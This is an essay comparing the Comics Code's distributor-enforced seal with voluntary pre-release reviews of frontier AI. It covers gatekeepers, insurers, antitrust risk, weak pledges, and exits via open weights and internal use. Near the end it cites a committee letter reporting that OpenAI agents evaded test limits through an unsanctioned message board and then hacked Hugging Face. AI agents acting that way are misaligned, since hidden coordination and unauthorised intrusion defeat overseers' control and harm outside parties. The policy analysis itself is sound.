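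Pressure from distributors was still working in 1966, twelve years after the Comics Code was adopted. That year King Features Syndicate, which owned Flash Gordon, started its own line of comics and left the seal off the first issues. Several distributors refused to take them. King then got the seal and used it on all its later issues.

### A distributor owned by a publisher

One powerful distributor was refusing comics before the Code existed. Independent News was a subsidiary of National Comics, which published Superman, but it also distributed other publishers' comics nationally. In *Testimony of Harold Chamberlain* (1954), Independent News's circulation director told senators that the company had dropped four titles since their April hearings, including *Frankenstein* and *Forbidden Worlds*, and that these would be off the newsstands within about a month. The publishers of *Black Magic*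 and *Adventures into the Unknown* could keep those titles only if they changed the contents.

National's *House of Mystery* stayed on sale, although Chamberlain conceded that it was the one National title the senators might put in the same category. He agreed with the subcommittee's lawyer that it was quite different from *Adventures into the Unknown*, so the decision may have been fair. National's owners had family ties to some of the affected publishers, which makes a plot against competitors less likely. Chamberlain explained the motive more simply, saying that the Superman comics were among the biggest groups in the country and that "we have a lot at stake in this business".

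Still, a company that published comics was deciding which comics from other publishers could reach the public. Independent News saw an issue only after the printer had finished it, while the Code office at least read the pages before printing.

### Why Dell didn't need the seal

Wholesalers made exceptions for Dell's comics and for *Classics Illustrated*. Dell's size explains much of this. According to Meyer, Dell published 15 per cent of the industry's titles but made about 32 per cent of its sales. Eleven of the 25 best-selling magazines on American newsstands, a list that included *Life* and the *Ladies' Home Journal*, were Dell comics. Dell printed about 30 million comics a month and sold more than 25 million of them, so wholesalers had few copies to send back. A wholesaler that refused Dell would have lost some of its best products.

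Wholesalers also had little reason to fear that parents would object to Dell's comics. Dell published no crime, horror, war or romance comics, and Meyer said that Walt Disney and the other owners of its characters acted as its censors, because they wouldn't let Dell misuse their characters. When the CMAA invited Dell to join, Dell's publisher, George Delacorte, complained that the CMAA regulated questionable comics when it should have eliminated them. He said Dell would join when the Code matched Dell's own standards.

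Wholesalers' reasons for accepting *Classics Illustrated*, which retold famous books as comics, are less clear. Its publisher, Gilberton, sold far fewer comics than Dell, so wholesalers could have managed without it. They probably accepted its comics because few parents would complain to a shopkeeper about an adaptation of a book like *Moby-Dick*.

The CMAA's first seventeen members claimed to represent 90 per cent of the industry's output. That can't have been right if Dell wasn't a member and accounted for 15 per cent of titles and nearly a third of sales. The Senate committee had warned that the seal would become meaningless if too many good publishers did without it. The seal kept its meaning, presumably because wholesalers could easily remember the two publishers without it, both of which had familiar names.

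Dell's exemption did little harm because its comics were mild. But the wholesalers were strictest with publishers they could easily replace. A gatekeeper for AI might likewise require a certificate from a start-up but waive it for a company whose model every customer wants. That would be much more dangerous than exempting Dell, because the most popular models tend to be the most capable.

### How Gaines gave in

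William Gaines, the publisher of EC, had neither Dell's sales nor its reputation. He held out for several months and cancelled his horror and crime comics, but distributors still wouldn't carry EC without the seal, so he joined the CMAA around the end of 1954. He would have lost almost his whole business if he had stayed out. In the earlier free-rider example, a threat of legislation couldn't impose that kind of penalty on a company that stayed out.

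Mitchell writes that EC's comics were "untouchable" even after Gaines joined the Code and got the seal. Wholesalers evidently remembered him, and one who had seen him on the front page of the newspaper could refuse his comics for that reason alone. EC needed the seal, but having it was not enough, which limits how much of the pressure on Gaines can be attributed to the Code.

### Who could do this for AI

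Several kinds of company could refuse a frontier model that skipped or failed a release review. None is known to have done so, but some have used their power over software for other reasons.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it controls | What it has done so far | Is its owner also a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | The processors that train and run models | No known refusal over a safety review | Nvidia makes some models, and Google designs its own chips |
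| Cloud companies | Rented computing power and catalogues of models for business customers | Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in 2021 | Yes: Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build models |
| App stores | Access to phones | Apple and Google removed Parler in 2021 | Google is a leading developer, and Apple builds mostly smaller models |
| Sites that host open-weight models | Easy downloads | Hugging Face disabled a model trained on abusive forum posts in 2022 | Hugging Face builds some models, but not frontier ones |
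| Corporate buyers | Revenue | Many require security audits of their software suppliers | Usually not |
| Government buyers | Contracts | A 2025 order set conditions on the political neutrality of models that agencies buy | No |
| Insurers | Cover for lawsuits and accidents | Some have sought to exclude AI from ordinary policies | No |

The big cloud companies are the closest equivalent to the comics wholesalers, because developers need huge amounts of computing power and only a few companies can supply it. But Google would be judging its own competitors, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, as Amazon has in Anthropic. A cloud company that turned away its largest customer over a bad test result would also lose more than a wholesaler did by returning a carton of horror comics.

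Nvidia, which has also signed the Joint Commitment, is in a slightly better position because selling chips is its main business. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one", according to Duball. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a developer that broke its promises, but it couldn't take back chips it had already delivered. It would also be punishing its own customers, and competitors would be ready to supply them.

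App stores have limited control over access to AI models. Apple could remove a chatbot's app, but people could still use the same model in a web browser, and businesses mostly reach models through a cloud service. Hugging Face has a similar problem with open-weight models. When it disabled the 2022 model GPT-4chan, people had already downloaded copies and could upload them to other sites. A site that hosts open-weight models therefore has to ask for the review before the first download.

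### Buyers and insurers

Business customers look like a more promising source of pressure to comply. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, several technology executives predicted that customers would come to expect the voluntary review in the June 2026 executive order. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet, a security compliance firm, said participation could become "an unofficial requirement". Another executive said that going through the review could be a "trust signal" for buyers.

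TechTarget names FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services) and SOC 2 (a type of audit of how companies protect customers' data) as precedents. Neither began as an obligation for most suppliers, but both now affect who wins contracts. The June order bars officials from turning the framework into a compulsory licence, but a bank can set its own conditions for buying software.

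These are still predictions, and a firm that sells compliance services has some reason to make them. Because the framework is secret, a supplier that says only that it took part tells a bank very little. Horwitz also thought large developers would cope with the process more easily than small ones, so a bank that demanded it might have fewer suppliers to choose from.

The government can use its own purchases more directly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order needed no act of Congress, and it didn't restrict what developers could sell to other buyers. It shows that a large buyer can impose a condition quickly, and that the condition needn't have much to do with danger, since an official has to judge the views expressed in a model's output to decide whether it is neutral.

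Insurers have the fewest conflicts of interest, because they don't build frontier models and they lose money if a model they cover does harm. But so far, some have preferred to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI liabilities. A developer learns from an exclusion that it has a problem, but not how to fix it. A policy that cost less for models with a good outside review would be more useful.

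Demand for such a policy may grow. Duball notes that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. But an insurer needs data on past losses to set a price, and there is little for models that attack a stranger's computer without being asked to. A catastrophe could also cause losses larger than the insurer could pay. Insurance could therefore encourage companies to guard against ordinary hacking and data leaks well before it did much to reduce the risk of an epidemic.

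### Promises without a penalty

The White House announced no sanctions for a company that breaks the Joint Commitment. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball points out that he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is the agency most likely to matter if a company breaks a public promise, because it can sue businesses that deceive their customers. It might sue a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one, but it probably wouldn't sue a company that hired a lenient auditor.

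Outside testers can't fill this gap on their own. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would add common standards of measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Evaluators would have a legal right of access, but that alone wouldn't oblige a company to act on their findings.

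Earlier AI pledges give some idea of how companies behave without a penalty. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined sixteen companies that had signed the commitments first made in July 2023. They used a scoring guide to grade each company on the eight commitments, based on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of a model, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

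Those zeros are better evidence that the public couldn't check the promise than that eleven companies left their models unprotected. A company might have excellent security and say nothing about it, perhaps sensibly, and this method would give it no points. But the public's inability to check is nearly as bad for enforcement, because a customer or reporter can't object to a breach that nobody outside the company can see.

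Other scorecards from 2025 measure safety and openness more generally. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers for its winter *AI Safety Index*. The panel relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, and it gave no developer better than a C+. In December the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, gave the companies it studied an average of about 40 out of 100 for openness, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies, so the drop exaggerates any decline, but the scores don't show steady improvement.

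At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Google promised to publish information about the risks of their frontier models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety document some weeks later. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise, and Google said it was keeping its commitments. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" version counted as a release, and no one had the authority under the Seoul agreement to decide.

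Nobody can yet score companies on the Joint Commitment, whose first deadline is 31 December 2026. A useful study would go beyond published documents to establish whether each auditor saw an unreleased model, what changes the auditor requested, and whether the company made them.

### Three industries with different penalties

Some other industries have tried voluntary regulation with no real penalty for breaking the rules. In others, retailers refused to sell products that didn't comply, or a government regulator could step in. The results differ a good deal.

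American chemical manufacturers started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of their trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested the programme's effect using the reports on toxic releases that plants had to send to the government. It compared each plant's releases between 1987 and 1996 with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members.

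The result was even worse in a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), which found that members' plants raised their pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Heavy polluters had a good reason to join, because they could share the reputation of cleaner companies without doing much. The programme later required outside certification, which suggests that its organisers had recognised this weakness. Dell had stayed out of the 1948 comics association because it feared that other publishers would benefit from its reputation in the same way.

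Video games had a stronger system. After Senate hearings on violent games in 1993, the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which gives each game an age rating. Console makers require a rating, and large shops generally won't stock a game without one. Shops also agreed not to sell games rated M (ages 17 and over) to younger teenagers.

To check whether shops complied, the FTC sent in 13- to 16-year-olds without an adult. In 2000, 85 per cent of them were able to buy an M-rated game. In the survey published in 2013, the figure had fallen to 13 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for R-rated films on DVD and 47 per cent for music with a parental warning. No federal law forbade any of these sales. The publicity probably helped, since shops could see that the government was checking and that other shops were doing better.

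This is close to the age limit that Fredric Wertham had requested for comics. The figures show that shops enforced the ratings, but not that the ratings were right or that the games would have harmed anyone. The system also managed a conflict of interest that cloud companies have. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo make games as well as consoles, but they rely on a separate board to rate everyone's games.

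In 2005 the board discovered that *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* contained a hidden sex scene that players could unlock. It raised the rating from M to adults only, major retailers took the game off their shelves, and the publisher had to make a new version without the scene. A reviewer can therefore penalize a company for something the review missed, but this penalty depended on being able to take the product back. It would do much less about an open-weight model with a hidden ability, because downloaded copies can't be recalled.

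American nuclear power companies founded their own regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, who include staff borrowed from other companies' plants, grade each plant and report the results to the chief executive of the company that runs it. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees's book about INPO is called *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the business for all the companies.

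INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO had more influence once the Commission had shown that it would act. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the 1980s, but government rules were also getting stricter, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

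The Joint Commitment currently has most in common with Responsible Care, though AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear, since one developer's accident could bring strict laws on all of them. Rubio-Licht reports Elon Musk's suggestion that rival developers test one another's models before release, which resembles INPO's use of borrowed inspectors. But AI has no equivalent of the Commission. A federal agency that could stop a release, even if it rarely did so, would make a private reviewer's complaints much harder to ignore.

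### When a refusal becomes a boycott

Competitors who agree to punish an outsider may break antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of American dress manufacturers, tried to stop companies from copying its members' designs by having members refuse to sell to shops that stocked copies. To enforce this boycott, the Guild sent inspectors into shops, held its own trials and heard appeals. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against the Guild. The Court called it, in effect, "an extra-governmental agency" and said that the boycott would be illegal even if copying were wrong under state law.

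A later case was closer to the comics seal. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put its seal on those it approved. A company called Radiant Burners said the association had twice unfairly refused to approve its product, under the influence of competitors, and that gas utilities then wouldn't supply gas to anyone who used it. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the company's lawsuit to go ahead because of the alleged agreement to withhold gas, not because of the testing.

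John Goldwater, the CMAA's president, seems to have known about the danger. According to Mitchell, he said that the distributors that belonged to the CMAA would not block comics without the seal because doing so was legally questionable. Wholesalers blocked them anyway. A wholesaler who decided on his own to refuse a comic was probably within the law, since a business can usually choose its suppliers. If wholesalers and publishers had agreed to block comics, they would have been in much the same position as the dressmakers. No court seems to have examined the arrangement. Gaines would have been the obvious person to bring a lawsuit, but he joined the CMAA instead.

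The television industry lost its code partly because of a rule about advertising. The National Association of Broadcasters had a code with its own seal, and one rule barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. The rule sounded considerate to the public, but it could also raise the price of the airtime broadcasters sold. The Justice Department sued in 1979, and in 1982 a federal judge ruled the provision illegal because it made advertisers buy more airtime than they needed. The broadcasters settled the rest of the case and abandoned the whole code soon afterwards.

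Sharing a warning about a new hacking method or writing a common test is fairly safe for AI companies under antitrust law. An agreement by several cloud companies to refuse any model without the Standards Authority's certificate would be much riskier, especially if Google helped to write the standards. An agreement to delay new models would be riskier still, because companies would be jointly holding back products that customers would otherwise buy. Musk's plan for rivals to test one another's models would also need care, because each company would learn what the others were about to release.

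### The American position on AI cooperation

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that customers sued the four companies in September, accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development, to the possible harm of paying subscribers. The subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement. Executives do not join a conspiracy just by publishing essays in favour of slowing down, but the suit gives their lawyers reason to worry about what comes next.

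Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The headline suggests that the administration thought they wanted to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development.

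*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse", though it accepts that safety talks could go ahead under some structure until Washington provides better leadership. The suspicion is reasonable, but the request doesn't prove bad faith. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also need to know that its competitors would do the same, and would want to avoid being sued for asking them.

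*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower bill that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would exempt AI companies only when they share information about threats. That would help them warn one another about an attack but wouldn't let them boycott an unreviewed model. No exemption of either kind seems to have become law.

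Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. The answer surely depends on the agreement. A two-week delay to fix a flaw that several models share is easier to defend than an open-ended pause.

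The companies could avoid much of the risk by separating the review from the refusal. The Standards Authority could publish its standards and list the models that had met them, and each cloud company, insurer or bank could then make its own decision. The comics wholesalers could have defended themselves in roughly this way. Under this arrangement, the Authority would not directly control the penalty.

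If the founders want more than that, they can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. They would have to describe in writing what they planned to do to a developer that ignored the Authority, and they haven't yet described this publicly.

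## How members leave

A penalty for leaving a voluntary review scheme works only while members have no other way to sell their products. For about twenty years after 1954, comics publishers had almost no way to sell except through wholesalers, who wanted the seal. Publishers could also leave in part, without resigning from the CMAA, by continuing to pay for its reviewers while selling some of their comics through outlets that didn't ask for the seal.

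### Spider-Man without the seal

In October 1970 an official at the National Institute of Mental Health, a US government agency, wrote to Marvel's editor-in-chief, Stan Lee, suggesting that Marvel put facts about drug abuse into its stories. Lee planned a three-issue story for *The Amazing Spider-Man*. Marvel submitted the first issue for review as usual, and the Code office rejected it.

In a later interview quoted by the comics columnist Cronin, Lee said that the Code forbade any mention of drugs, so the reviewers were right by their own rules, but that he said "Screw it" and took the seal off. He misremembered the rule. The 1954 Code did not mention drugs, and the office was relying on the catch-all rule about taste and decency. The office was also inconsistent, since its reviewers had approved a DC comic with scenes of opium dealing in 1967, as 50 Year Old Comics' *Amazing Spider-Man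 #96 (May, 1971)* (2021) points out.

Nyberg, working from the CMAA's files, describes something closer to a negotiation. Marvel asked permission to publish the issues, the CMAA refused, and the request set off a review of the whole Code. Minutes quoted by 50 Year Old Comics complicate this account slightly, because they show that the publishers invited revisions in June 1970, four months before the government's letter. The publishers kept the ban on stories about addiction in the meantime, so somebody had presumably already raised the subject.

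In December the publishers agreed on looser rules for crime, sex and horror. On 28 January 1971 DC proposed an amendment to let comics deal with drugs, poverty, race relations and other real problems in an "instructive positive fashion". Marvel supported it, but Archie, Harvey and Charlton voted it down.

Marvel went to press anyway. On 1 February, about a week before the first issue went on sale, the CMAA held a special meeting to reprimand the company. Charles Goodman, representing Marvel, promised that after the three issues the company would publish nothing else without the seal. John Goldwater, the CMAA's president, told the *New York Times*, "Everyone is entitled to one slip." Carmine Infantino, DC's editorial director, had sided with Marvel in the vote but said DC would not publish a drug story without approval.

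The revised Code took effect on the day of that meeting. It relaxed the rules on crime and sex and let vampires and other monsters return, though publishers still could not put "horror" or "terror" in a title. The ban on drug stories lasted until April. By then all three Spider-Man issues had reached the newsstands, and apparently no distributor, retailer or parents' group had complained. The CMAA's board voted unanimously for a guideline that allowed stories to present addiction only as "a vicious habit". Stories could not show how people bought or took drugs, dwell on the profits, or suggest that the habit was easy to break.

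Cronin argues that the public reaction, not Marvel's breach, changed the board's mind. The dates support him, because the board had refused the change in January, when it already knew what Marvel wanted. But the public would have had nothing to react to without the breach.

In 1966 several wholesalers refused to carry King's Flash Gordon comics without the seal, yet five years later they evidently carried an unsealed Spider-Man. They may have made an exception for a best seller backed by a government letter, or they may have stopped caring about the seal. If they had stopped caring, any large publisher could have left the Authority in 1971. None tried, so it is hard to know which explanation is right.

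### A second way to sell comics

Publishers bore the cost of copies that newsstands didn't sell. In the direct market, which the comics dealer Phil Seuling started in the 1970s, comic shops got a larger discount but could not return unsold copies, according to EBSCO. In 1979 and 1980, Marvel began supplying any direct-market distributor that could meet a minimum of $3,000 in sales.

Sales of one 1985 issue of *Superman* show why publishers liked the direct market. DC sent about 186,800 copies to newsstands and sold 59,900, so more than two-thirds went unsold. It sold about 36,800 more through the direct market and didn't have to take any of those back. Comichron (2011) pieced these figures together partly from an internal Marvel document.

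The direct market grew quickly. GoCollect, a site for collectors, puts the direct market's share of comics sales at 6 per cent in 1979, 20 per cent in 1982 and about half in 1985. The comics blogger rsmwriter (2023) also gives about half for Marvel's gross sales in the mid-1980s. For the *Superman* issue, the share works out at only 38 per cent. These numbers are rough and don't all measure the same thing, but even 38 per cent is far above the 1979 figure.

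Comic shops had less reason than newsdealers to insist on the seal, since many of their customers were older collectors. New publishers such as Pacific Comics could therefore start up without ever joining the CMAA. Existing members left more slowly, one title at a time. Deverell, in *This isn’t a mudhole… It’s an operating table*, describes how DC withdrew *The Saga of the Swamp Thing*, a horror series written by Alan Moore. In 1984 the reviewers rejected issue 29, and DC decided to stop submitting the series. The seal appeared for the last time on issue 30. A DC editor told readers that direct-market orders had risen by half in six months.

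After defying the reviewers over three issues, Marvel promised to comply in future. DC later defied them over a whole series, kept the extra sales and remained a member in good standing.

Members also set up separate imprints for comics they never meant to submit. Marvel's Epic imprint published *Elektra: Assassin*, a violent series by Frank Miller, and DC later gathered many of its adult titles under the name Vertigo. The 1989 revision formally allowed members to skip review for comics they kept off the newsstands, provided they told retailers about any adult content.

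Deverell suggests that companies kept paying for a review they were avoiding because the seal gave them a "paper shield". In the 1980s campaigners were attacking rock lyrics and video games, and a publisher that most people associated with sealed superhero comics was less likely to attract attention for its unsealed ones. The seal was now protecting its members' adult comics, whereas in 1954 Dell had refused to share it with crime publishers.

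Comics without the seal still faced some control. In 1986 Diamond, a large distributor, told publishers to identify the contents of adult comics clearly when shops ordered them, and suggested full refunds for shops that feared for their reputations. Lone Star Comics, in Texas, required children to get a parent's approval before buying mature titles, a rule close to what Fredric Wertham had asked the senators for. DC began labelling some covers "suggested for mature readers".

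### The last members

By 1999 newsstands accounted for only about 14 per cent of Marvel's circulation. In 2001 the reviewers rejected an issue of *X-Force*, a superhero series. Marvel published it without the seal, as it had with Spider-Man, but this time it also withdrew from the Code and began rating its own comics. DC stayed for another ten years. When it announced in January 2011 that it was dropping the seal, Archie was the only other publisher still using it, and Archie soon dropped it too.

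CBLDF's *Amazing Spider-Man Anti-Drug Story Hastened Demise of Comics Code* (2017) partly credits the Code's demise to Marvel's decision to print a rejected comic in 1971. The episode may well have made the reviewers look foolish, and it got the drug rule changed. But Marvel returned to the Code, no other publisher followed its example, and the system lasted another forty years. Marvel printed another rejected comic in 2001, and that time it left. The biggest difference was that it no longer needed the newsstands. It also had new owners, and the public had become harder to shock, so the comparison isn't perfect.

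The growth of the direct market of comic shops ended the Code, but slowly. Smaller markets outside the Code had done the CMAA little visible harm. *Mad* had sold as a magazine since 1955, and Marvel itself published black-and-white horror magazines in the 1970s. Around 1985 Marvel and DC could already sell perhaps half of their comics without the seal, but it still helped them sell the other half. Marvel stayed for about 16 more years and left with an act of defiance, and DC stayed for about 26. Nyberg connects the Code's decline to the disappearance of comics from general retailers as well as to the growth of comic shops, and both seem necessary.

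### Ways around an AI review

An open-weight release resembles the direct market in that people can get the model without going through a cloud company or app store that might ask for a review. Open-weight models are also close to closed models in quality. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. He used general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous ability.

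Three months isn't long for anyone relying on a review of closed models. Suppose reviewers find that a new closed model can break into hospital networks, so its developer holds it back for 30 days and then releases it with safeguards. If open-weight developers match that ability three months after the release, hospitals have about four months from the discovery to fix their systems. That time is useful, but the review gives hospitals little else.

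Some developers are outside the agreements. Moonshot is a Chinese company, so American promises do not bind it. Amazon is American but did not sign the Joint Commitment, and it released Ergo's weights on 1 December, two days before the signatories agreed to their deadlines. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law.

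At the compulsory stage Hassabis proposes, officials could order an American cloud company to stop renting out a Chinese model that hadn't passed review. They would find it much harder to stop someone from running a downloaded copy on their own computers.

A developer can also use a model privately for months, and an AI agent can act while it is still inside the company. Murphy's reviewers had no equivalent problem, because an unpublished comic couldn't hurt anyone. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah to Britain's minister for AI, describes how several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test in July by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face. Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A review that begins 30 days before release is too late to address the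 risks of internal use.

A strict release review might make private use more attractive. A company whose model speeds up its research could keep that benefit and avoid review of that model by releasing only weaker versions. The Joint Commitment handles this better than the June executive order because the Commitment's controls are supposed to apply during training. *Guardrails for growth* still lists poor controls on training, containment and internal use among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

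### Dropping a promise

The simplest way for a company to leave is to change its own rules. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

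Critics were still angry about the February decision in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the decision, and the statement's signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The signatories probably did not all object for the same reason, since some want AI to develop faster.

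Anthropic's argument is serious and follows from the free-rider problem, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is mainly useful when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company would least want to stop. If close rivals are also a good enough reason to drop the promise, outsiders should never have relied on it much. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change, which is better than quietly breaking a pledge while keeping it on paper.

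Marvel needed its competitors' votes to change the drug rule in 1971, whereas Anthropic didn't need anyone's vote. The Joint Commitment makes withdrawal more public, but it has the same basic weakness as long as companies can leave without consequences.

### Early exits and permanent copies

The CMAA had about 25 years before the direct market became a serious alternative. By then nearly everyone in the trade knew its seal, and publishers had built their newsstand business around it. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, if it launches, will have to persuade companies to join when open-weight release, foreign developers and private use are already available as alternatives. An AI company considering membership in 2027 would be in much the same position as a comics publisher considering the CMAA in 1985, except that the new authority would not have a well-known seal to offer.

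An AI developer's exit could also do more damage than a comics publisher's. The CMAA could manage without Dell partly because no single comic mattered very much. If reviewers saw 19 of the 20 frontier models released in a year, their coverage would be better than the CMAA's ever was, but those reviews wouldn't reduce the danger from the twentieth if it were an open-weight model that could help someone make a pathogen.

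*Guardrails for growth* describes open-weight models as "difficult to control once released". It lists weak safeguards for irreversible release and the government's lack of power to stop a deployment as separate gaps. This makes sense, because an order to stop can work on a model that runs on its developer's servers but comes too late for one that people have downloaded, so open-weight models have to be checked before they are uploaded. The report also notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee Britain's AI Security Institute access to a model before release.

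CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a tiered approach, in which a release is more or less open depending on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. A developer might, for example, offer a model through its own servers for three months, let outsiders attack it, and publish the weights only if they found nothing alarming. The delay would hurt researchers and small companies, but less than never getting the open version.

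"Irreversible" also needs some qualification. A downloaded model keeps its abilities, but it gradually becomes less useful to a hacker if programmers use newer models to find and fix software flaws. This is much less reassuring for biology, because nobody can protect people against a new virus in a few months.

### Measuring exit

The most useful figure would be the share of all frontier models, including open-weight and foreign ones, that outsiders had tested before release. A figure that counted only members' models could stay at 100 per cent while most people switched to models that nobody had reviewed. The CMAA would have seen this problem coming in comics if it had tracked the direct market's share of sales between 1979 and 1985.

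For open-weight models, it would be encouraging if Moonshot or Amazon gave outside testers the weights before publishing them, and more encouraging if one of them then delayed a release because of what the testers found, since a review that never delays anything may be a formality. For private use, companies could publish the date staff first used a model and the date an outsider first tested it. If outside testing usually starts months later, the review misses a period in which models have already caused trouble.

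Companies will sometimes have good reasons to change their pledges, so banning changes would be a mistake. They could instead promise several months' notice of any change and apply the old rule to any model already in training. Anyone who thought the new rule was too weak would then have time to object before it applied to a model.

Some departures would not be a bad sign. Marvel replaced the seal with its own ratings, and some comic shops ended up with age rules that suited older readers better than the Code had. An AI company that left the Standards Authority because it wanted stricter auditors would reduce membership without making anyone less safe. How such a company handled its next model would be worth checking.
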